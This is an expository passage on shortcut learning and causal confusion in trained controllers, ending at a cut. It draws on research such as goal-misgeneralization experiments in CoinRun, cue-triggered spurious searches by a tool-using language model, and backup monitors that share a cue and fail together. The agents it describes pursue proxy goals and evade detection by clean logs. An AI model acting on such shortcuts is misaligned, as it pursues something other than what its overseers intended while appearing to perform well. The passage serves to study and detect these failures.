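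Let *y* be the carbon dioxide excess. Without fans, a share *p* of it remains a minute later, and each unit of fan speed removes *q*. The operator sets the fans to *g* times the excess. The excess a minute later is then (*p* − *qg*)·*y*, plus random fluctuations. If *g* never changes, the logs determine only the combination *p* − *qg*, just as the training records in the previous section determined only w_x + 3w_v. Here are three stations that produce the same logs when *g* is 1:

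| Station | *p* | *q* | Share left after a minute, *g* = 1 | Share left after a minute, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughty, with useless fans | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Some draught, with working fans | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Sealed, with powerful fans | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If somebody switches off the fans, the air clears by itself in the draughty station but not at all in the sealed one. Nobody could detect this difference from the logs for *g* = 1. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that even knowing *g* doesn't help, but changing it does, as the last column shows. For a process with one input and one output, switching between two suitable settings is generally enough. Adding an independent signal to the input also works, whatever the feedback. Gustavsson and colleagues also warn that engineers can't in general tell from the records alone whether the records were sufficient.

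The independent signal has to vary enough, and the usual test is persistent excitation. A signal is persistently exciting of order *n* if no weighted sum of *n* successive values, with fixed weights that are not all zero, is always zero. A constant signal reaches only order 1, because the difference between successive values is always zero. A single sine wave reaches order 2, and a random sequence reaches any order. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that, for a common family of linear models, closed-loop data are enough to identify the model if the probing signal has a high enough order, even though the target stays constant.

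Engineers can sometimes identify a closed loop without excitation from outside it. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković show in *Informative data* that random fluctuations inside the process can be enough if the controller is sufficiently complex compared with the process. If the station's operator used the previous minute's reading as well as the current one, fan speed would no longer be an exact multiple of the current excess, and engineers could eventually determine both *p* and *q* from ordinary logs. For simpler controllers, Gevers and colleagues calculate exactly how much outside excitation must be added.

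Outside excitation produces informative data, but it makes control worse while the experiment lasts. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where engineers needed new data because the data recorded under the original controllers were poorly suited to building the model that a better controller needed. In mobile wireless systems, the excitation takes up space in every data packet, which includes a sequence that carries no information so that the equipment can keep adapting.

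The ventilation can stay on during such an experiment. Gustavsson and colleagues found that open-loop experiments are not necessarily better than closed-loop ones that disturb the output equally. Their rule of thumb is to control the process as tightly as possible and then add a disturbance until the output varies as much as safety allows.

These results concern how the air responds to the fans, but the same reasoning applies to how the controller responds to its inputs. Adding a random signal to the fan speed would reveal *q*, but finding out whether the controller uses the clock or the crowd requires an intervention test on one of them.

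### Failures too rare for a trial

The clock will eventually stop on its own, so a long enough trial would expose the fault. To work out how long, suppose that each day has the same probability *p* of a failure (not the *p* in the table) and that the days are independent. Then the probability of *n* days without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 days without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3% a day, or roughly one failure a year.

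The bound means that a controller with a true rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% probability.

If a clock stops on average once in 3,650 days, the probability that it stops at least once during a 1,000-day trial is 1 − (1 − 1/3650)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 24%. About three trials in four would therefore end without an incident, even if the controller were certain to fail as soon as the clock stopped. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 3,650 days, the engineers would need about 10,950 days (30 years) without a failure.

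The engineers could run the trial in 11 stations at once and collect the same number of station-days in under three years. But that works only if the clocks fail independently. If one master clock drives them all, the engineers learn little more from 11 stations than from one. In a wide deployment, failures also start sooner. With separate clocks in 100 stations, one will stop about every five weeks.

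The assumption of a constant rate may be wrong too. Clocks wear out, so a trial with a new clock is little evidence of how it will perform in its tenth year. A new timetable permanently changes the rush hours, and a trial that ended before the change contains no information about it. The arithmetic also counts only recorded failures. A trial of 1,000 days might well include twenty or thirty late football matches, but if nobody measured the air on those nights, the record would still show no failures.

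### Monitors that share the cue

A common safeguard is a second system that checks the first or takes over from it. Its value depends on whether the two fail together. Suppose the main controller and its backup each fail once in 3,650 days. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 36,500 years. If both follow the clock, they will fail together every ten years, and the backup adds nothing. Even if only one failure in ten comes from a shared cue, they will fail together about once a century. Reliability engineers call failures with a shared source common-cause failures.

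Training the second system on the same records makes an overlap likely. Suppose the main controller has the weights (0.2, 0.6) from the previous section, the monitor has (0, 2/3), and an alarm sounds when their commands differ by more than 3. With a crowd of 10 and *v* stuck at 0, the controller's command is 2 and the monitor's is 0. The correct command is 20, but no alarm sounds because the two commands differ by only 2. A different type of network may not help, since several types of image network in the experiments by Shah and colleagues relied on the same handwritten digit.

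A monitor that looks for unusual inputs may also miss the fault if it checks each one separately. A clock showing 2:30 is ordinary, and so is a full platform, but the combination is unusual. A carbon dioxide alarm with a fixed threshold is more dependable because it wasn't trained on the records and so can't have picked up the cue. It won't keep the air fresh, but it will alert staff to the problem within minutes.

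Disagreement between models is more useful when engineers deliberately give the models different inputs. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act as many policies, each given only some of the observed variables. They ran a mixture of these policies, found the situations in which the policies disagreed most, and asked the expert what to do there. In the station, a policy given only the clock and one given only the crowd would agree on an ordinary day but disagree on the night of a late match. The operator's answer that night would distinguish between the two explanations. The method depends on such a situation occurring and on the crowd and the clock being separate inputs.

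### Does the fault expose itself?

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks people worry too much about this kind of error. In an essay on the tank story, Branwen traces versions of it back to 1992 and concludes that it is an urban legend, which probably grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but argues that the story exaggerates it, and that systems pursuing the wrong goal deserve more attention. Branwen also made the objection in JoshTriplett's thread that dataset bias tends to become apparent as soon as people use the system.

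The tank story supports this. In one version that Branwen collected, the researchers hand the network to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it does no better than chance. The weather had matched the presence of tanks only in the researchers' photographs, so the shortcut failed on the first new pictures.

Whether a shortcut is detected in use depends on how often the cue and the causal variable diverge. If they diverge with probability *p* on any given day, the chance that they do so at least once in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the tanks, *p* is close to 1 and the fault appears on the first day. For the station clock, *p* is 1/3650 and the fault will probably not appear during a 1,000-day trial. Branwen's claim therefore holds when the cue is absent in use, but not when it is present at first and breaks later.

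Besides the pedestrian signals that misled the new driver, the thread contains another example of a cue that was present during use. One commenter had worked on a self-driving model car that steered by the lights above it instead of the lanes on the road. The team discovered this through a method that shows which parts of the picture affect the output, not through a crash. Someone replied that a car trained only to copy human steering would crash anyway because it could not correct its own errors, but that kind of crash would not have shown anyone that the car was following the lights.

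Branwen was more worried about adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to fool a network, because systems vulnerable to them "work great in the field right up until a hacker comes by". The same is true of a controller that relies on a public clock that anyone can tamper with.

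## Experiments that plant a cue

The arguments so far show that training can produce a controller that follows a cue, and that this can go unnoticed because scores are good and logs are clean. They don't show that real networks behave this way. Experimenters can test whether they do by planting a cue. They add something to the training environment that accompanies the causal variable but has no influence on the right action, train a controller, and then break the link between the cue and the variable. In a simulated station, for example, they could put a clock on the wall, train the network, and then set the clock wrong.

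Experimenters who plant a cue know what it is and whether the task depends on it. But a drop in performance when the cue changes doesn't prove that the controller used it, since a network may also do badly because the altered scene looks unfamiliar. A careful experiment therefore trains a second controller for comparison, in the same way except that the cue carries no information. If both are tested in the same altered scene and only the first fails, the correlation in its training data is the cause, barring chance differences between training runs.

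Planting a cue shows that a controller can learn a shortcut, but not how often this happens. Experimenters choose cues that are easy to see, and usually make them perfectly reliable during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples reveal little about how likely such failures are in practice. They would like someone to vary, at test time, the features that stay fixed during training and count what fraction cause problems.

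### The previous action as a cue

De Haan and colleagues' brake-light example is a thought experiment with this design. It compares the controller that waits for the brake light with one that learns from the same recordings with the dashboard covered. Both match the human driver closely in training, but only the second drives well on the road, even though it has less information. De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

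In the experiment, the controller received the expert's previous action as an extra input. Experts often repeat what they did a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the next one well without being a reason for it. The five tasks were MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen, and the comparison networks saw the screen without it. In the other two tasks, the comparison networks received random noise in place of the previous action. Both sets of networks had identical designs and learned from the same demonstrations.

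All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those without the cue approached the expert's reward with more demonstrations, while those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. The Pong policy mentioned earlier, which played worse despite its lower held-out error, was the one given the number.

Measurements from MountainCar help explain why the controller relied on the cue. De Haan and colleagues calculated how much information each input gave about the expert's next action. The cue, which was the previous action, gave 0.654 bits. Of the two real causes, the car's position gave less, at 0.377 bits, and its speed gave slightly more, at 0.707 bits.

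A standard statistical search for causes would not have helped in MountainCar, because it would have found that none of the three inputs influenced the expert. Such a search tests whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous moment is known. All three inputs then carried less than 0.03 bits, because the car's position and speed follow from where it was and what the driver did a moment earlier.

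Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, put the same kind of number on the screen in 27 Atari games. In Pong, they too found that accuracy on held-out demonstrations did not predict the score in the game. They also ran the reverse experiment, covering the scoreboard in ordinary Pong. A network trained with the scoreboard visible played poorly whether or not they covered it later, while one trained with it covered also coped with the normal screen. The scoreboard is part of the original game, so the problem is not limited to planted cues.

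De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and others on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks had the same design, but one also received the car's recent path. That network predicted held-out driving better, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and needed about twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). Overfitting can't explain the worse driving, because the held-out predictions improved. De Haan and colleagues call the result strong evidence of causal confusion. It is weaker evidence than their own experiments provide, though, because the recent path contains useful information, such as the car's speed, as well as traces of the driver's earlier actions, and nobody varied those traces separately.

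*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) reports actual rewards for three simulated robots given the previous action as a cue. It tests behaviour cloning and GAIL, in which the learner practises in a simulator while a second network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

| Average reward | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,570 | 9,892 | 4,585 |
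| Cloning, no cue | 127 | −359 | 153 |
| Cloning, with cue | 209 | −297 | 160 |
| GAIL, no cue | 3,506 | 4,059 | 3,847 |
| GAIL, with cue | 579 | 1,367 | 2,052 |

The cue appears harmless to the cloned controllers only because they had learned almost nothing from the few demonstrations available. A planted cue can't reveal a shortcut in a controller that fails with or without it. GAIL performed much better without the cue, and its reward fell by between 47% and 83% when the cue was added.

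That result conflicts with de Haan and colleagues, who found that the cue made no significant difference to GAIL. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement. Qi and colleagues list the cue among the changes between the training and test environments, whereas de Haan and colleagues compared learners as they practised with and without it. A learner that practises with the cue can discover that relying on it doesn't work.

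### The coin at the end of the level

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can learn to follow something that accompanies the reward instead of the thing that produces it. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program can generate an unlimited number of levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing them. But the coin is at the far right in every level, including the test levels, so an agent that only moves right does as well as one that looks for the coin.

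In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of a game with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere the character could reach. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The cue was already part of the game rather than planted by the researchers, who noticed it and moved the coin.

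The coin often lies in the agent's path, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random coin positions, while a baseline agent that wasn't aiming for the coin got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues also tested whether the agent was aiming for the coin by making the coin invisible, and the agent's reward hardly changed.

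The end of a level is on the right and has a wall. To find out which feature the agent was using, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The training method also uses a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The two networks had therefore picked up different cues, neither of them the coin, even though they learned together from the same levels. An engineer who used the critic to check the agent would have learned nothing about the coin.

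Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. When conditions change, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly. The fan controller that follows the clock is a marginal case, because setting a fan speed takes little skill.

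They also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is heading for some goal, or it is merely reacting in fixed ways to what is in front of it. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the path is more probable under the goal explanation. On a small grid, the test gave a path that led efficiently to the wrong square a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and a path that mostly wandered about 7%. The researchers produced those paths with simple rules instead of trained networks, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. In CoinRun, they judge by watching what the agent does.

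An example from Shah, Varma and colleagues shows that goal misgeneralization can do more damage than incompetence. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. In training, it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then substituted a partner that took a wrong order. The agent kept following, was penalized repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent became incompetent and got stuck, which usually brings little or no penalty.

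Sometimes the agent itself breaks the correlation. In another of their games, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. The researchers trained it in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. The rules and the map hadn't changed, but by destroying the monsters the agent had created a situation it hadn't met in training, which is a risk in any closed loop.

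### How much variation prevents the shortcut

A few exceptions in the training data can be enough to weaken a shortcut. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. In Shah, Varma and colleagues' version of the experiment, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

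Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until this region was quite large, even though the corner no longer accurately marked the cheese's position.

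An imperfect cue can also be a step toward the reward. In another maze, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

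In one maze experiment, an agent that had learned to go to a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. There was no right answer, because nothing in its training had favoured colour or shape. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour more than shape. This preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

### Rooms with painted walls

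Colour also misled a simulated household robot. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to find objects such as a fridge, sofa or bed in 20 simulated houses, each with a red kitchen, a green bedroom and a blue living room. In five new houses with the same colours, the agent found the object 68% of the time. When the researchers repainted only the room that contained the object, its success rate fell to 30%. Its score for taking a short route, in which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

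Some of the fall could be due to unfamiliarity, since the agent had never seen a blue kitchen, for example. A further comparison helps to rule this out. The researchers repainted other rooms too, sometimes giving one of them the target room's old colour, a change they called deceptive. In the other houses, that colour was absent. Both kinds of house were unfamiliar, but the agent did worse in the deceptive ones, even when the others had more repainted rooms.

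The agent also gave up sooner in the deceptive houses. In one example, it had learned to look for green walls instead of a bedroom. It went to a living room that was now green, ended the search when it saw the sofa, and never looked in the bedroom. When the house had no green room, it explored much more before failing. Unfamiliar colours alone wouldn't send an agent to a particular wrong room.

The set-up made it unusually easy for the agent to rely on colour. Every object of a given type looked the same in all the houses. The researchers had also removed the windows and wall decorations, and they deliberately used few training houses. The experiment shows that an agent can search for a wall colour instead of a room, but the fall from 68% to 30% does not estimate what would happen to a robot trained in thousands of varied homes.

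### Markers in a language model's instructions

Language models that use tools are controllers too, since they decide when to run a search or a program. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The factual questions usually call for a web search, and the mathematics problems for Python code. In each training run, the researchers added a marker to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. One marker imitated the source label of a web index, another was the word "reference" in brackets, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags.

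They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the marker. The problems came from DeepMath, which was used in training, and from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems not used in that training.

| Marker | Problems | Search rate with marker | Search rate without | Accuracy with marker | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
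| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Reference | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Reference | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |

Adding a marker raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points in a model trained without markers, so the correlation in training caused the larger increase in the model trained with markers. Yang and colleagues measure the shortcut by the difference in search rates. They also define a worst-group gap, the error on the worst-affected group of questions minus the average error, but don't use it to measure the shortcut.

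The web-index marker had the largest effect on searching and almost none on accuracy. The model could run a pointless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. A test or reward based only on final answers would not detect this. The answer tags reduced accuracy by 8.6 points on DeepMath and 11.8 on GSM8K. The formatting instruction itself may have caused some of that drop, because a model trained without markers also lost 5.2 points on DeepMath when it received the instruction.

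When the researchers attached markers that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems in training, the effect was not comparable, and the markers produced hardly any extra Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model having learned to use search well but not Python, which left no new behavior for the marker to trigger. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

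The marker's meaning also mattered, and a shortcut apparently formed most easily when the marker was already related to searching. When the researchers attached the programming markers to the factual questions, those markers raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. The evidence that competence plays a role is weaker, because it comes from one model and two tasks, and the model learned only one of them.

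Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer tags accompanied factual questions. With a perfect correlation, the tags raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points when 90% of the tagged questions were factual, 11.7 points at 80%, and zero at 70%. At 50%, where the tags carried no information, the increase was 2.1 points, so differences of that size are probably noise. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is tentative.

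Exceptions in 10% or 20% of the tagged examples did not prevent this shortcut, whereas 2% made a large difference in CoinRun. Part of the reason may be that the language model had only 30 training steps, while the CoinRun agents played for 200 million time steps. As the fan example showed, gradient descent can take much longer to learn from rare exceptions than to reduce the average error.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a fuller set of controls. In *Of Chains and Gains*, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to rate the technical quality of images, rewarding it for agreeing with human ratings. The model doesn't control anything, but it learns from a reward as a controller would. They added a cue to the written instructions. In one version, a neutral sentence appeared eight times with good images and once with poor ones, in about 90% of the training examples. In others, the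 cue was an arbitrary letter A or B, or a statement that the image came from a good or bad source. A control model received the same cues in shuffled order.

The table shows the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order and 0 means no agreement.

| Cue | Cue in training | Cue as in training | Cue removed | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
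| Repeated sentence | informative | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.594 |
| Repeated sentence | shuffled | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.825 |
| Letter A or B | informative | 0.843 | 0.821 | 0.799 |
| Letter A or B | shuffled | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.819 |
| Stated source | informative | 0.881 | 0.781 | −0.027 |
| Stated source | shuffled | 0.823 | 0.821 | 0.819 |

The models that used the cue looked better than the controls while the cue was reliable, but reversing it made them worse. Even the meaningless letters had some effect, but an explicit statement of the quality had a much larger one. This fits what Yang and colleagues found about the meaning of markers.

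When the repeated sentence was removed, the model rated images as well as its control did, so it had learned to rate them but followed the cue when it was present. The model trained with the stated source did worse than its control once the statement was removed (0.781 against 0.821), so it had learned the cue in place of some of what the control learned.

Li and colleagues also tested a cue that the model already followed before they trained it, a "preliminary rating" of 1.50 or 4.50. Changing this rating from 1.50 to 4.50 raised the untrained model's own rating of the same image by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The shift was 1.37 points after training in which the preliminary rating was informative, and 0.007 points after training with shuffled ratings.

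## Cues that game-playing agents found by themselves

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the cue before training. In other studies, researchers train an agent in the usual way in an unmodified standard simulator, look for the features it uses, and then hide or alter those features to see whether it does worse. A cue found this way is better evidence that ordinary training produces shortcuts, because nobody made it conspicuous or perfectly reliable for a demonstration. But researchers can test only the cues they think of, so these studies can't show how common shortcuts are either.

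### The timer in Sonic

The closest real counterpart to the station clock is the on-screen timer in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the game, rewarding them for moving right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard at the top left of the screen.

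In one further test, the agent saw only the scoreboard, without Sonic, the enemies or the ground, and it still reached a reward of 5,000, the mark at which the researchers stopped training. In another, the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 unfamiliar levels. The average reward rose by about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40.

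So the agents could do well on the training levels using only the scoreboard, and seeing it made them worse on new ones. Neither test measures how much an ordinary agent relied on it. Even with the scoreboard covered, the agents earned no more than a quarter of the 5,000 mark on new levels, so the scoreboard explains only a small part of the gap. Other cues may explain some of the rest, such as the clouds and background textures that the maps also highlighted. These slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards, so they also indicate progress.

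Song and colleagues call the problem observational overfitting. In their simplified model, the agent sees some features that mean the same thing on every level and others that are specific to one level. If it trains on a single level, it can get the right command from either set or any mixture of the two, just as many pairs of weights worked for the fan controller. In simulations of a linear controller, the loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

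An agent that fails in this way may still have the right information inside it. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using small mazes where the colour of a locked door and its key indicated where the door was. With every door and key turned grey, an agent that had seen the whole maze in training lost 0.91 of a possible 1. Retraining only the part of the network that chooses actions recovered 0.65 of that, so the part that processes the picture had kept much of the useful information. A second agent, which had never been able to see the door and had to go by colour, lost 0.84, and the same retraining recovered only 0.23. These figures varied a lot between runs. A Sonic agent could be like either of these agents, and we couldn't tell which from its score.

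### Why a timer is enough

In a deterministic game, where the same actions from the same starting point always have the same result, an agent can use a timer alone and ignore the rest of the picture. Once a skilled player has finished a level, anyone who repeats the same actions at the same moments passes through the same situations and gets the same score. An agent can therefore play as well as the skilled player by following a table of times and actions. A network that receives only the latest few frames can't count the steps itself, but it can read the time from a timer on the screen.

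Sonic is slightly harder because 47 levels share the timer, so the same reading can require different actions on different levels. The agent could still do well if one routine works tolerably on most levels, or if the other numbers on the scoreboard help it tell the levels apart.

Agents could score well in Atari games by memorizing a sequence of actions, because neither the original console nor the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for testing agents on its games, had a source of randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It records every sequence of play it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. In a 2015 evaluation, it outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

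Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A sequence of ten actions, each different from the one before, then goes exactly as planned only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). They compared the Brute with DQN, a well-known method that trains a neural network to play from the screen.

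| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, with repeats | DQN, no repeats | DQN, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The repeats ruined the Brute's performance but hardly affected DQN's. Both methods learned from scratch under each condition, so the table shows that DQN can learn to play when the game isn't deterministic. A DQN agent trained without repeats may still have memorized parts of a game.

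Some researchers had tried milder remedies, starting each game with a random number of idle steps or from a random point in a human player's game, but these were less effective. Machado and colleagues note that the game remains deterministic after the random start, and methods like the Brute still do well.

Sticky actions soon became common. The research software *Dopamine* (2018) turned them on by default, after tests in which they usually lowered scores but did not change the ranking of two learning methods. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used them in all its experiments because an algorithm can otherwise score highly by memorizing good sequences of actions.

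### Walking without looking

Determinism isn't the only thing that lets a timer do well. Some tasks are rhythmic, and a fixed rhythm may be good enough even if the details vary. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this on five simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward. Each joint follows a wave,

*q*(*t*) = *a* · sin(θ(*t*) + φ) + *b*

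where *q* is the joint's target position, *a* is the size of the swing, *b* is its midpoint, and φ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, which lets a leg swing forward faster or slower than it pushes back. Nothing in the formula depends on a sensor, so a computer could work out the whole walk before the robot took a step. A search procedure tuned about a dozen numbers for each robot, whereas the neural networks used thousands.

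After a million steps of practice, SAC, the strongest reinforcement learning method, beat the oscillators on four of the five robots. On HalfCheetah, it scored 10,538 against 2,400. But the oscillators won on Swimmer, by 356 to 240. Raffin and colleagues judged the oscillators' overall performance comparable to that of PPO, another widely used method. They had expected the Swimmer result, but not the oscillators' success with one-legged and two-legged robots, which seem to need feedback to keep their balance.

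The oscillators are open-loop only at the level of the learned controller, because a simple feedback circuit underneath measures the joints and drives them toward their target positions. The oscillators also did worse when random pushes disturbed the robots, and they can't recover from a fall.

Sensor failures had no effect on the oscillators, as expected, but SAC's scores fell quickly when one sensor became noisy or stuck at a fixed value. The task hardly required that sensor. When the researchers added noise to it during training, SAC learned to do without it and performed well. Ordinary training had therefore made the controller depend on an input it didn't need.

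Raffin and colleagues also moved both controllers from a simulator to a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. SAC was faster than the oscillators in the simulator but slower on the robot. Its speed fell from 0.81 to 0.04 metres per second, while the oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC had learned jerky, high-frequency commands that the real motors couldn't follow well, so its drop in speed isn't evidence of a shortcut.

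If a timer can do well on a benchmark, a good score there is weak evidence that a controller responds to its surroundings. Engineers can check for this by running a controller with no sensors. For the station, they could replay the average fan speed for each minute of the day. If that schedule scores 95 on a simulated month and the trained controller scores 96, the month contains too few unusual days to tell the two apart. This check evaluates only the benchmark. A timer could run HalfCheetah tolerably, but SAC depended on its sensors, so it clearly wasn't acting as a timer. A controller that easily beats the timer may still be following an incidental cue.

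### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Many agents that play the Atari game Pong watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Each side moves a paddle up and down to return the ball, and the computer opponent constantly moves its paddle toward the ball's height, with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the height of the ball and that of the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by looking at the opponent's.

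Researchers discovered by accident that their Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle and made little use of the ball. They had built agents whose decisions they could read as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities such as the distance between two objects. The tree for Pong used the vertical distance between the two paddles. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the steadier signal.

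They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both their own agents and ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play, although saliency maps for the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. A version of the readable agent that never received the opponent's position could play with or without a visible opponent, so the task was still feasible. In the ordinary game, this version beat its opponent by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the version that received the position.

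Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, so a better test leaves the paddle visible and breaks only its connection to the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues ran this test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) on agents trained with six methods, freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball moved toward the agent. The table gives the typical margin of victory, negative when the agent loses.

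| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent frozen while the ball approaches |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing badly, even though their opponent had become no harder to beat. Human players did better after the same change. IMPALA's small drop is within the uncertainty of the measurements, so this shortcut isn't inevitable. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's training method probably explains its better results, but leave the question to later work.

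Both studies used sticky actions with the usual probability of 25%, and this did not prevent the shortcut. Sticky actions break the link between the time and the state of the game, but the opponent follows the ball however the game goes.

Blüml and colleagues made similar changes to 17 games in all and found that every method they tested did worse overall. For 15 of the games, they also had more than 100 people practise the original, play it for 15 minutes and then play a changed version for another 15. People improved on 13 games and got worse on two. The agents got worse on most, and even IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

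The paper attributes these failures to shortcuts in general, but the evidence is weaker outside Pong. In a boxing game, all six methods went from winning comfortably to losing narrowly when the colour of the agent's character changed. The new colour may just have been unfamiliar, since the test doesn't identify a cue that the agents had used in place of something else. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey, scores fell from thousands of points to fewer than 100 when the researchers removed the monkeys that attack her. But Delfosse and colleagues had found that punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey, so the agents may have learned exactly what was rewarded, which would be a fault in the reward.

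### A reward function that watched the score

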